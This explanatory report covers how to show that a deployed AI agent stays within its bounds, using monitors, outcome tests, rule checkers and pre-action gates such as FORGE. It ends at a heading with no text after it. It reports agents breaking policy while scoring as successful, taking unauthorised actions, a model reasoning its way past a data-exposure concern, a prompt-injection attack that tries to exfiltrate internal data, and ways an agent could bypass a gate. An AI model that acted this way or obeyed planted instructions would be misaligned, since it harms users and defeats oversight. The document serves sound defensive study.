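# Assurance methods for showing that a deployed AI agent operates as intended

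## What does it mean to show that an agent operates as intended?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that sends an email, moves money or edits a file. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it, but an agent can make a wrong payment or delete a file directly. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* described a consumer agent that works across a customer's apps. It can, for example, notice that a recently purchased television has become cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the customer approves.

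Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a stated claim about a system is true. For agents, the most important claims are about bounds, which are stated limits on what the agent may do, such as a daily cap on payments. The specification is the full written set of bounds, in ordinary or formal language. Two kinds of component help keep an agent within its specification. A monitor is a program or model that watches a run (everything the agent reads, says and does in one task, in order) and can raise an alarm. A gate is a check that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect.

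Since before language models existed, people who build or run dangerous systems in aviation, nuclear power and railway signalling have had to argue that those systems are safe before they enter service. Certification rules for airliners require more severe failures to be less probable. Nuclear and railway regulators ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The gate comes from computer security, where James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program makes to protected data. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to examine completely. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) places current gates for agents in this line of work and lists what agents change: a check may rest on a fallible judgement, an action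 may be irreversible, and text from strangers can steer what the agent proposes next.

### The deployment is the thing to assure

Experiments from 2026 give good reason not to assume that a model shown to be safe will be safe in every product that uses it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines the object of assurance as a deployment: one specific combination of model, prompt, policy, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any part creates a different deployment, because it may change the agent's runs.

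The software around a model, called the harness, can greatly change how an agent behaves even when the model stays the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested several GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses for scientific work. It made each request three times and counted the request as a failure if any of the three answers was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the direct requests when tested alone and on 72% inside a harness named DrugAgent. Inside another harness, STELLA, its failure rate stayed at 2%, and none of the five harnesses raised the rate for the newer GPT-6-Luna. The effect therefore varied with both the harness and the model, and testing GPT-5.2 alone could not have predicted its failure rate inside DrugAgent.

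Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, found a similar gap in coding agents. They built 212 tasks that each contain a trap, and paired each with a harmless twin to check that the agent could do the work. The model GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the twins in both the Mini-SWE-agent and Codex harnesses, but it caused harm on 28.4% of the eligible trap tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. Both harm rates are high partly because a task counted as harmful if any of its four runs caused harm, and because the researchers switched approvals off, but the harnesses did not differ in either respect. Feng and colleagues point to Codex's instructions, which tell the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the query. In one Codex run, the model Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data, considered pausing, and then cited the harness's approval policy as a reason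 to proceed. Codex's instructions can hardly be the whole explanation, since Kimi-K3's overall harm rate barely differed between the two harnesses (39.6% and 43.6%).

Like rates, safety rankings do not reliably carry over from one deployment to another. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 pairings of model and harness and found that the order of models by safety can change substantially with the harness. An operator who swaps the model, edits the prompt or adds a tool therefore has evidence only about the previous deployment. Researchers have given this problem little attention. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers by main concern, and 14 dealt chiefly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

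### An assistant with three rules

Ray supplies an example small enough to reason about completely. An assistant acts for one user through two tools, send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount), under three rules:

1. The data rule: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. The cap rule: never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a fixed cap.
3. The revocation rule: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

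A short program can check the cap rule. It keeps a daily total for each recipient and tests whether each proposed transfer would push that total above the cap. With a cap of $500 and $430 already paid to a plumber today, a transfer of $70 passes and one of $71 fails. The check requires a complete record of transfers and a clock that the assistant cannot set, but it doesn't require any judgment about the recipient.

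The revocation rule is simpler still, because it depends only on whether permission is recorded as revoked when the assistant tries to send something. If that record is in the email and payment systems, the revocation works even if the assistant ignores a message telling it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes incidents in which users tried to redirect an agent, failed, and had to stop it from outside the interaction.

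Only half of the data rule can be checked by lookup. The address is either on the approved list or not, but no list shows whether the text contains personal data. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a case that shows the difficulty. Shane Mac, a chief executive, set up an agent to send a monthly report on his own bank accounts to him alone. The agent posted the report in his company's Slack, in a channel whose name resembled that of his private group chat. His head of product had the full text and still mistook the figures for the company's bank balance. Software can search for card numbers, but whether a balance is personal or corporate depends on whose account it describes, and any checker, human or machine, will sometimes get that wrong.

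The operator could avoid the judgement by adopting a stricter rule that the assistant may email only people on the list. A program can check exactly whether the assistant follows this rule, and an assistant that follows it also follows the data rule. However, the assistant then couldn't email someone who isn't on the list, such as a new plumber.

### Success, detection and compliance

People who ask whether an agent "works" may be asking whether it succeeds at its tasks, whether a monitor catches its violations, or whether it stays within its bounds. Evidence about one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

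An agent can be scored as successful while violating policy, as happened in some of the 456 published runs that Huang examined. The agent handles customer service for a telephone company in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In one run it looked up a suspended line, read that the contract had ended, restored the line anyway, which company policy forbids, and then handed the customer to a human. The run scored 1.0 because the scoring required only the hand-over. The agent saw a record of an ended contract in 32 runs. It restored the line in 30 of them, and 22 of those 30 counted as successes. The model dates from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but scoring that doesn't check how the agent reached the result would miss the same violation from any model.

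Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in an earlier version of that benchmark and concluded that 27–78% of reported successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the domain. They counted misstatements of policy and unanswered questions as violations, as well as forbidden actions, and used another language model to judge them. Even at the low end of that range, the success rate is a poor measure of compliance.

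An agent that does no damage may also not be operating as intended, because it may take actions the user has not authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately defined task completion and unauthorised actions for each of 286 tasks. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, some of which also failed at the task. The rate was about the same whether the action would do direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so these rates are for agents with no gate to block such actions.

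A monitor's detection rate is the share of known violations in a labelled test set that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant actions or runs that it flags. Both rates measure the monitor's accuracy, not how often the agent commits violations. A monitor can have a 95% detection rate whether the assistant it watches leaks personal data once a year or once an hour.

### Within the written bounds, or as intended?

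Even if the assistant follows all three rules in every run, it could still pay a fraudster $400, which is under the cap, or send them $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later. If the operator gave it a tool for posting to Slack, it could repeat the leak of Mac's bank report there without breaking the data rule, which covers only email.

Huang's telephone runs contain a real example. One rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling extra data, and the agent never violated it in the 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty remained. It later read the same figure again, then sold a top-up for $2. The agent followed the rule, but whoever wrote it presumably also wanted the result of the check to affect the sale and did not write that down.

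Everyday instructions leave out even more. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving the files to the trash and deleting them permanently both fit the instruction, but only moving them to the trash is a reasonable reading, because it can be undone. Users report both overreach and excessive caution. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 498 cases of agents exceeding the intended scope of a task and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, but also 81 of agents asking when they should have acted.

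Mirto and colleagues class goals such as "act helpfully" or "escalate appropriately" as partial and dependent on context, and a specification that just says "do what the user intends" sets a goal of the same kind. No program can check such a goal against a record, so a judge would have to decide the whole question of whether the agent met it. The data rule has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

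Showing that an agent operates as intended takes two arguments, one that the deployment stays within its specification and another that the specification captures what its writers meant. Nearly all the technical methods support the first. The second depends on people who know what the agent is for, and on records of past trouble, such as the 44 real incidents from which Zhang and colleagues built their tasks. This second argument is never quite finished; Huang's framework includes ways to find missing requirements but no way to certify that none remain.

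### Four kinds of claim

Evidence about compliance also varies in strength, and Huang sorts the resulting claims into four kinds. The table gives an example of each for the assistant, using invented figures.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | In every run, the day's transfers to any one recipient total at most $500. | Every transfer passes through the gate, and the clock and running totals are correct. |
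| Count on a named test set | In the 120 runs of test set A that offered personal data and an unapproved address, the assistant emailed the data in none. | The test records and their labels. The count covers no other runs. |
| Risk bound | With 95% confidence, the probability that a run in ordinary use emails personal data to an unapproved recipient is below 1%. | The test runs are a fair sample of ordinary use. |
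| Descriptive statistic | In November the monitor raised an alarm on 0.3% of runs. | The monitor's log. The figure sets no limit on violations. |

An exact claim holds for every run, provided that its listed assumptions hold. It is the strongest kind of claim and also the easiest to apply to the wrong system. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden line restorations against a gate for that one rule, and the gate rejected all 30. With the gate in place, the claim that no forbidden restoration occurs is exact, provided that every restoration request passes through the gate and the gate keeps the relevant history. Theorems determine which rules a gate can enforce in this way. The gated agent is a different deployment from the agent that produced the 30 violations, whose record is unchanged. Nobody continued running the gated agent after the refusals, so there is no evidence about its other behaviour.

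A count of violations in a test does not bound the risk of violations in deployment, though it is often mistaken for such a bound. Seven of the twenty rules that Huang audited were not violated in any of the 456 runs, and he records them as established on that test set only. Any bound on the probability of a violation applies to a particular mix of customers and requests, and a published collection of runs does not specify the mix that a working deployment would meet.

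The word "certified" can leave unclear which kind of claim is being made. Ray uses it only for enforcement that is exact as long as the facts supplied to the gate are correct, and for a bound on risk under explicit statistical assumptions. Neither guarantees that the assistant is safe in general.

The assistant's cap and revocation rules can support exact claims, but its data rule can support a risk bound at best, as long as it depends on a fallible judge. If the operator replaces the language model, the argument for the cap still holds because it depends only on the gate, the clock and the running totals, while the figures for the data rule have to come from new runs.

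## Why is a monitor's detection rate not enough?

Suppose a monitor checks the assistant's actions against the data rule. It flags 95% of violations and 1% of compliant actions, both on a labelled test set and in use. The number of violations it misses over a million actions still depends on the base rate, which is the share of actions that break the rule.

| | 1 action in 10,000 breaks the rule | 1 action in 100 breaks the rule |
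|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Violations flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
| Violations missed | 5 | 500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

If a fraction p of an agent's N actions are violations, a monitor with detection rate d misses N × p × (1 − d) of them. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is f, the share of its alarms that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). Both formulas depend on the base rate p, and you can't get p from a test set because whoever builds the set chooses how many violations to include.

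The share of alarms that are real matters because people have to read the alarms. At the lower base rate, a reviewer reads about 106 alarms for each real violation. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation for monitors of coding agents. The best monitor, a language model prompted to judge each step, flagged 95.4% of the runs in which the agent did something harmful outside its task, and 5.6% of the clean runs. Half the runs in that test were violations. At a base rate of 8.1%, which the researchers chose as more realistic, 60% of the monitor's alarms would be real. If one run in 1,000 were a violation, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real by the same formula.

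It also matters whether a rate is per action or per run. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) calculates the probability of at least one false alarm in a run as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of calls and p is the probability of a false alarm on each call, assuming calls are independent. At 15 calls, about the average in its test, a 1% false-alarm rate per call becomes 14% per run.

### One monitor, several detection rates

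The example assumed that the monitor does as well in use as in testing. Results for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, suggest that this assumption can be far wrong. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. Anthropic wants it to catch dangerous actions that the user did not intend. In one such case from the company's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository.

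According to gu-log (2026), a technology blog, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, but 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample is so small. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test whose designers placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. The classifier missed 115 of 142 violations (81%) in that test.

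These results are compatible because each detection rate was measured on a different mix of violations. An operator needs the rate for the mix their agent produces, and the closest of the three mixes is probably the one with the fewest examples.

The designer can also raise the detection rate somewhat by accepting more false alarms. The first of the classifier's two stages, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. The full classifier cut the false alarms to 0.4% but missed 17% of the overeager actions.

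### Huang's 456 telephone runs

A monitor can also have a good detection rate for the wrong event. Huang's experiment on the telephone company's agent shows this most clearly, because he checked the same runs in several ways. The experiment covers 114 tasks, with four runs of each. Huang took twenty rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, in the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that", and people audited the rules. He then added one checking method at a time and counted the runs that at least one method had flagged.

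| Method added | What it looks for | Runs it flags | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | A wrong final state or a missing required action | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of a written rule anywhere in the run | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | A sale or a claim of success that the agent's own readings do not support | 117 | 401 |
| Monitor trained on outcomes | Early steps that resemble those of failed runs | 183 | 407 |

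The rule checker's count of 338 is not the number of harmful runs. Many of the breaches are skipped steps, such as failing to confirm that a SIM card works after the customer reseats it, and four of the rules depend on fault data that the agent never saw. The count also leaves out a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs.

The restored line from the previous section shows why the rule checker added so many runs. This kind of outcome test can require an action, such as the hand-over to a human, but cannot forbid one, so restoring the line after its contract had ended did not affect the score. The rule checker catches the violation because it examines the whole run.

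The rule checker missed the $2 data top-up, which the agent sold after reading that the customer had plenty of data left. The agent had checked the usage, obtained the price and stayed under the 2-gigabyte limit, so it broke none of the nineteen rules other than the formatting rule. The outcome test failed this run but did not show that the sale was unjustified. The support check flagged the sale because it compares a top-up with the agent's own reading of the allowance. Most of its other flags were for runs where the agent ended by claiming a fault was fixed when its last diagnostic did not show that. The outcome test passed 71 of the 117 runs with unsupported actions or claims.

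No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. This is weak evidence that they were compliant, because they could contain a kind of failure that none of the methods checks for.

### Why the monitor missed every forbidden restoration

Huang trained his monitor, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the early part of a run whether the run would fail the outcome test. He set its threshold to limit false alarms to at most 10% of successful runs. The monitor flagged 161 of the 231 failures, a detection rate of 70%, but it flagged none of the 30 runs with a forbidden restoration.

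The labels largely explain this. The outcome test had scored 22 of those 30 runs (73%) as successes, so the monitor was trained on those 22 as examples of what not to flag. Across the whole collection, only 49% of runs succeeded. If the monitor learned anything from forbidden restorations, it learned to associate them with success.

When Huang retrained the monitor on labels for the restoration rule, it caught 22 of the 30 breaches, although 42 of its 64 alarms were false. The run records therefore held enough information to find most of the breaches, but training on outcome labels had led the monitor to ignore it. Huang found the same contrast in runs of another model, GPT-4.1, where the outcome-trained monitor caught none of 22 breaches and the rule-trained monitor caught 20.

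Shared labels can also make evidence look stronger than it is. The monitor and the outcome test flagged 161 of the same runs. If they had flagged runs independently at their own rates, the expected overlap would have been 183 × 231 / 456, or about 93. The agreement is high because the monitor was trained on the test's verdicts, though an operator might present it as two methods confirming each other. Huang counts two sources with shared labels as one. The monitor and the rule checker, which do not share labels, overlapped on 131 runs, close to the 136 expected by chance.

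### The missing term

Huang turns this blind spot into a bound. Let V be the event that a run breaks a rule, and F the event that it fails the outcome test. Every run that breaks a rule either fails the test or passes it, so:

P(V) = P(V and F) + P(V and not F) ≤ P(F) + P(V and not F)

The last term is the probability that a run breaks a rule but passes the outcome test. Of the 456 telephone runs, 338 broke at least one of the nineteen rules, and of these, 178 failed the outcome test and 160 passed. In total, 231 runs failed the test, so the bound is (231 + 160) / 456, or 86%, against a true share of 74%. The bound is loose because some runs failed without breaking a rule. Without the last term, it would have been 51%, which is wrong because it is below the true share.

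Better outcome testing cannot supply the second term. An operator can get a more precise P(F) by running the outcome test on ten times as many tasks or training a better predictor of its verdicts, but neither step checks passing runs for violations. A test that always passes has P(F) = 0 with certainty, even though the agent could be breaking a rule in every run. Adding a check for forbidden restorations to the outcome test would shrink the second term, but only because the test would then check compliance with that rule.

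Suppose an operator shows with 97.5% confidence that at most 2% of runs fail the outcome test, and with 97.5% confidence that at most 1% pass it but contain a violation. Then at most 3% of runs contain a violation, with at least 95% confidence, even if the two pieces of evidence are not independent.

### Looking for violations among the successes

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for violations that outcome tests miss, in which an agent skips a required check but still reaches the right result. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking "made this morning", and the agent cancels it without looking up the date. If the customer is telling the truth, the final state is correct. The researchers turned each policy rule into a short program, replayed it at every action that changed the airline's records, and searched the earlier steps for the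 information the program needed. Across six models, 8–17% of the successful runs that changed records lacked a required check.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar measure to individual actions. In successful runs of a standard agent, 25.4% of record-changing calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks lacked a check. Whether these near misses are violations depends on the wording of the rule. An agent that cancels a booking without checking the date breaks the rule "check the date before cancelling" but may well comply with "cancel only within 24 hours of booking".

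Existing labels are often no help. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled two sets of benchmark runs because they lacked the policy-compliance labels it needed. In one set, 123 of 164 runs by the model GLM-4.7-Flash contained at least one violation. Outcome labels can also mark correct behaviour as a failure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that correctly told a customer that two remaining flights cost $708 in total, but failed because the scoring program required the text "1628".

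The cheap way to search the successes is to have another language model judge each run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 customer-service runs. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. In a sample of 120 runs, people confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation it should have kept. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered fully correct.

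A simpler check that uses no model caught all 11. It tests whether the agent changed the records when the task called for a change and left them unchanged when it didn't. Someone has to mark in advance which tasks call for a change. The check also doesn't test whether the change was correct, so it passed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

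Human labels can be unreliable too. Im and a second person, working from the same policy, agreed on whether a run was compliant in 74% of cases, even after they had met to settle their criteria. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.306, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people disagree this much about which runs violate a rule, a monitor's detection rate for that rule depends heavily on whose labels the tester uses. The problem is much smaller for a rule such as the daily cap, where the tester can work out the label by arithmetic.

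### Violations that no single run shows

Unlike the violations discussed so far, some can't be seen in any single run. Suppose the assistant pays a plumber $300 in a morning run and another $300 in an afternoon run. Neither run exceeds the $500 daily cap, but the total does. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this pattern, in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy, and lists cumulative sums as one of its forms. Keeping a record of the whole day will show the breach.

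Some requirements cannot be checked from a record of runs, however long it is. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why. An ordinary property divides runs into allowed and forbidden ones, and a system has the property if all its runs are allowed. One bad run is therefore enough to show that a system lacks a property such as "Do not write to the network after reading a file". A hyperproperty is a requirement on the set of all of a system's possible runs. The paper's examples include a limit on the average response time over all runs, and noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret clearance have no effect on what other users can observe.

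The assistant could easily face a requirement of this kind. Suppose it reads the user's bank balance and later offers the plumber $400 for a repair. The user would not want the offer to depend on the balance. Even a perfect monitor couldn't determine from that one run whether it did. A tester has to change the balance, keep everything else the same and compare the offers, with many runs for each balance because a language model's output varies even when its input doesn't. Since no single run violates the requirement, a test set of labelled runs contains no violations to detect, and the monitor's detection rate for this requirement is undefined.

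Consistency has the same structure. Huang writes it as a limit on the probability that two runs of the same task lead to different decisions. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times, and GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its retail trials. It succeeded in all four trials on 58% of the tasks and in at least one on 92%, so the result varied between trials on about a third of the tasks. Whether a customer with one of those tasks gets help is a matter of luck, and no one could tell that from the record of a single trial.

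### What monitors add

A rule checker finds only breaches of written rules, while a monitor can also flag other behaviour. In Huang's experiment, the monitor flagged six runs that passed the outcome test, broke none of the nineteen rules and had no unsupported action. Nobody has confirmed that anything went wrong in these runs, so they are leads for a human reviewer. Some will presumably result in new rules.

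Monitors can also raise the alarm early. In one of Huang's runs, the monitor's score crossed its threshold at step 4. The run lasted 107 steps and never fixed the customer's picture messages, though no single action in it lacked support. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a stronger monitor of the same kind. With a nominal limit of 10% false alarms on successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of the failures across four benchmarks, and gave earlier warning than the older methods they compared it with. However, they added a separate check to find out whether agents had followed five retail rules, and it found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes.

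A monitor's detection rate doesn't measure whether its alarms come at the right time or whether acting on them helps. Felicia and colleagues compared their language-model judge with a list of 847 text patterns. The judge detected 95% of the bad runs, and the list detected 86%. In the bad runs each detected, 89% of the judge's alarms came within three steps of the agent's first harmful step, compared with 23% of the list's, which is about the same as for alarms at random steps. Most of the list's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Even a well-timed alarm helps only if interrupting the agent does more good than harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* concludes that the main benefit lies in knowing when not to interrupt.

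An operator choosing between a monitor and a tired human reviewer may not need a bound on missed violations. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. That is a good reason to use the classifier in place of approval prompts, but it doesn't show how many violations remain.

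A measured detection rate can also help answer that question, as long as it covers the same rule and the same kinds of violation as the claim. Suppose people review all of the roughly 10,000 alarms from the monitor at the start of this section and find 95 real violations. If the 95% detection rate holds in use, there were 95 / 0.95 = 100 violations and the monitor missed 5. If it detects only 19% in use, as the Claude Code classifier did in the stress test, there were 95 / 0.19 = 500 violations and it missed 405, even though the alarms would look almost the same.

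The operator can tell these cases apart by having people check a random sample of the actions that the monitor did not flag. A sample of 10,000 should contain about four violations if the detection rate is 19%, and most likely none if it is 95%.

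## What can a check before each action guarantee?

A gate can prevent a payment that a monitor may flag only after the money has been sent, because the software that runs the agent's tools does not carry out an action until the gate allows it. Suppose the assistant proposes to transfer $70 to the plumber. The gate looks up the relevant facts, such as the total paid to the plumber that day and whether the user has revoked access, and applies its rules to them. If every rule allows the transfer, the payment system sends the money and the gate adds $70 to the total. If any rule forbids it, no money moves and the assistant receives a refusal.

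The gate's guarantee can cover runs that nobody has tested, because the gate only has to give the right answer to each action the language model proposes, without predicting what the model will propose.

### A rule about where information came from

Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate whose rules can take those earlier events into account. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to email internal data to an outside address. Reading the document, reading an internal file and sending an email are each harmless on their own. The harm comes from sending an email that depends on both the attacker's text and the internal data.

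The operator writes FORGE's rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and".

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)` | An event is tainted if it is untrusted input. |
| `Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e')` | It is also tainted if it depends on a tainted event. |
| `HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e)` | An event carries secrets if it is sensitive input. |
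| `HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), HasSecret(e')` | It also carries secrets if it depends on an event that does. |
| `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)` | Block an action that sends something outside, is tainted and carries secrets. |

To apply these rules, FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the later ones it may have influenced. The attack produces this event graph:

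1. The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document.
2. The agent calls the file-reading tool on the document.
3. The tool returns the document, which FORGE records as untrusted input.
4. The agent calls the tool again, on an internal file.
5. The tool returns the file, which FORGE records as sensitive input.
6. The agent proposes an email to an outside address. The email depends on events 3 and 5.

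The email is tainted because event 3 is, and it carries secrets because event 5 does. All three conditions for a denial hold, so FORGE blocks the email before it is sent. If the agent had never opened the internal file, the email would have been tainted but free of secrets, and the rule would not have blocked it. The rules for taint and secrets are recursive, so they also work when the influence passes through a long chain of messages and tools.

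FORGE can't detect which parts of a conversation influenced the model's output, so it treats each output as depending on everything the model had been given. This errs towards blocking, so once the agent has read both files, it can't send even a harmless email to an outsider. Missing a real dependency would be more dangerous, because the gate could then allow a leak.

### Results on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues first tried the rule on a small scale. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini sent a top-secret file to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. When FORGE enforced the rule, the agent leaked nothing in five trials and still completed the harmless task each time.

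The larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads while doing banking, travel and office tasks. The researchers ran a GPT-4o agent through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, five times, under two FORGE policies. The broad policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. It also blocks disclosures of confidential data to recipients without clearance. The finer policy checks the origin of individual details. For example, it can allow an email after the agent has read an untrusted document if the recipient's address came from the user. In the results below, every agent also had the user's request repeated to it after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

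| Added defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, broad policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, finer policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The finer policy is about as secure as the broad one and lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks is still 21 percentage points lower than with no policy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current agent would probably have different completion rates and might resist more of the attacks unaided.

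AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the attacker's actions. Without the attempts that FORGE blocked, the success rates fall to 0.3% for the broad policy and 0.2% for the finer one. In every remaining successful attack, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply to the user, which required no tool call for the gate to check.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

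According to Basin's (2012) summary, Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that monitors a running system can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. The cap rule is a safety property because the payment that takes the plumber's total above $500 breaks it permanently.

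Ray adapts this result to agents, whose actions may be irreversible. The gate must never let through actions that break the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and must never block or change anything in a run that complies. A gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can work out, from past actions and the facts supplied to it, whether the next action would break the rule. Ray proves this for gates with a particular kind of memory, such as a counter for each recipient, and then extends the result to any gate that a computer can run.

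A gate that never interferes with compliant runs cannot enforce a rule that is not a safety property. The proof is that such a rule forbids at least one run that, after every step, could still turn into a compliant one. The gate has to allow each of those steps, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

"Every payment is later confirmed" is a rule of this kind. When the agent proposes a payment, no confirmation exists yet, but one may follow. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the rule is broken and the money has gone. Waiting can't show that the rule has been broken, because a confirmation could still arrive the next day. Monitors in older theory can enforce this rule by holding back the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate of the kind Ray studies must decide when the agent proposes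 the payment.

The operator can often substitute a rule that a gate can enforce, such as "no payment without prior confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", though the second rule still permits one payment that nobody ever confirms. A deadline sets the moment when a missing confirmation becomes a breach, but a gate can't make anyone confirm in time.

Huang's telephone rules include some that a gate can enforce and some that it can't. One rule requires the agent to run a diagnostic after fixing a device, which it failed to do in 23 of the 435 runs where the rule applied. No gate could have ensured compliance, because refusing actions can't make the agent perform one. A gate can enforce the rule against restoring a line after reading that its contract has ended, even though that rule also seems to concern the future. When the agent proposes to restore a line, the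 gate checks whether any earlier record showed an ended contract.

The theorem also does not cover requirements that compare several runs, such as keeping the assistant's offer to the plumber independent of the user's bank balance. A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no offers after the assistant has read the balance. FORGE's similar rule about secrets blocks emails that may depend on secret data, whether or not they do.

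### What the guarantee assumes

Huang's restoration gate, which rejected all 30 recorded breaches, supports an exact claim only under certain assumptions. Any other gate needs the same four:

- Every relevant action passes through the gate.
- The facts are true, and still true when the action takes effect.
- The rules express what their writers meant.
- The trusted components, which are the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, are intact.

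An agent can bypass the gate if it has another way to perform an action. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. If the assistant could run code and had the bank password, it could pay the plumber without proposing a transfer. One possible remedy is for the operator to keep the password out of the agent's reach, since FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it.

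The restoration gate also depends on the telephone company's records. It can guarantee that the agent never restores a line after reading a record that the contract has ended. Huang lists as unsupported the claim that the agent never restores a line whose contract has actually ended, because the data doesn't show the contract's true state. If the company enters a termination a day late, the gate could allow a restoration before the record is updated.

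A gate can also correctly enforce a rule that is wrong. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, a few attacks without the repeated request tricked the agent into booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had set a price limit, but the finer FORGE policy had no rule about hotel prices. Such rules are complicated to write. When a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the directory listing and allows only its deletion. But after the deletion, the next file is the largest in a new listing, and the agent could delete that too. Palumbo and colleagues had to add a rule to prevent this. Translating ordinary language into formal rules can also introduce errors.

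A program can find some mistakes before the gate goes into use, such as a rule that can never block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule language, but that one can for a restricted language that can express the assistant's cap and revocation rules.

FORGE's trusted components are the code that intercepts actions, the event graph and the policy engine. The language model is not one of them, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the model proposes. The guarantee fails if the policy lets the agent edit the rules or tamper with the gate's own process, and Palumbo and colleagues explicitly exclude such policies.

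### Facts that change between the check and the action

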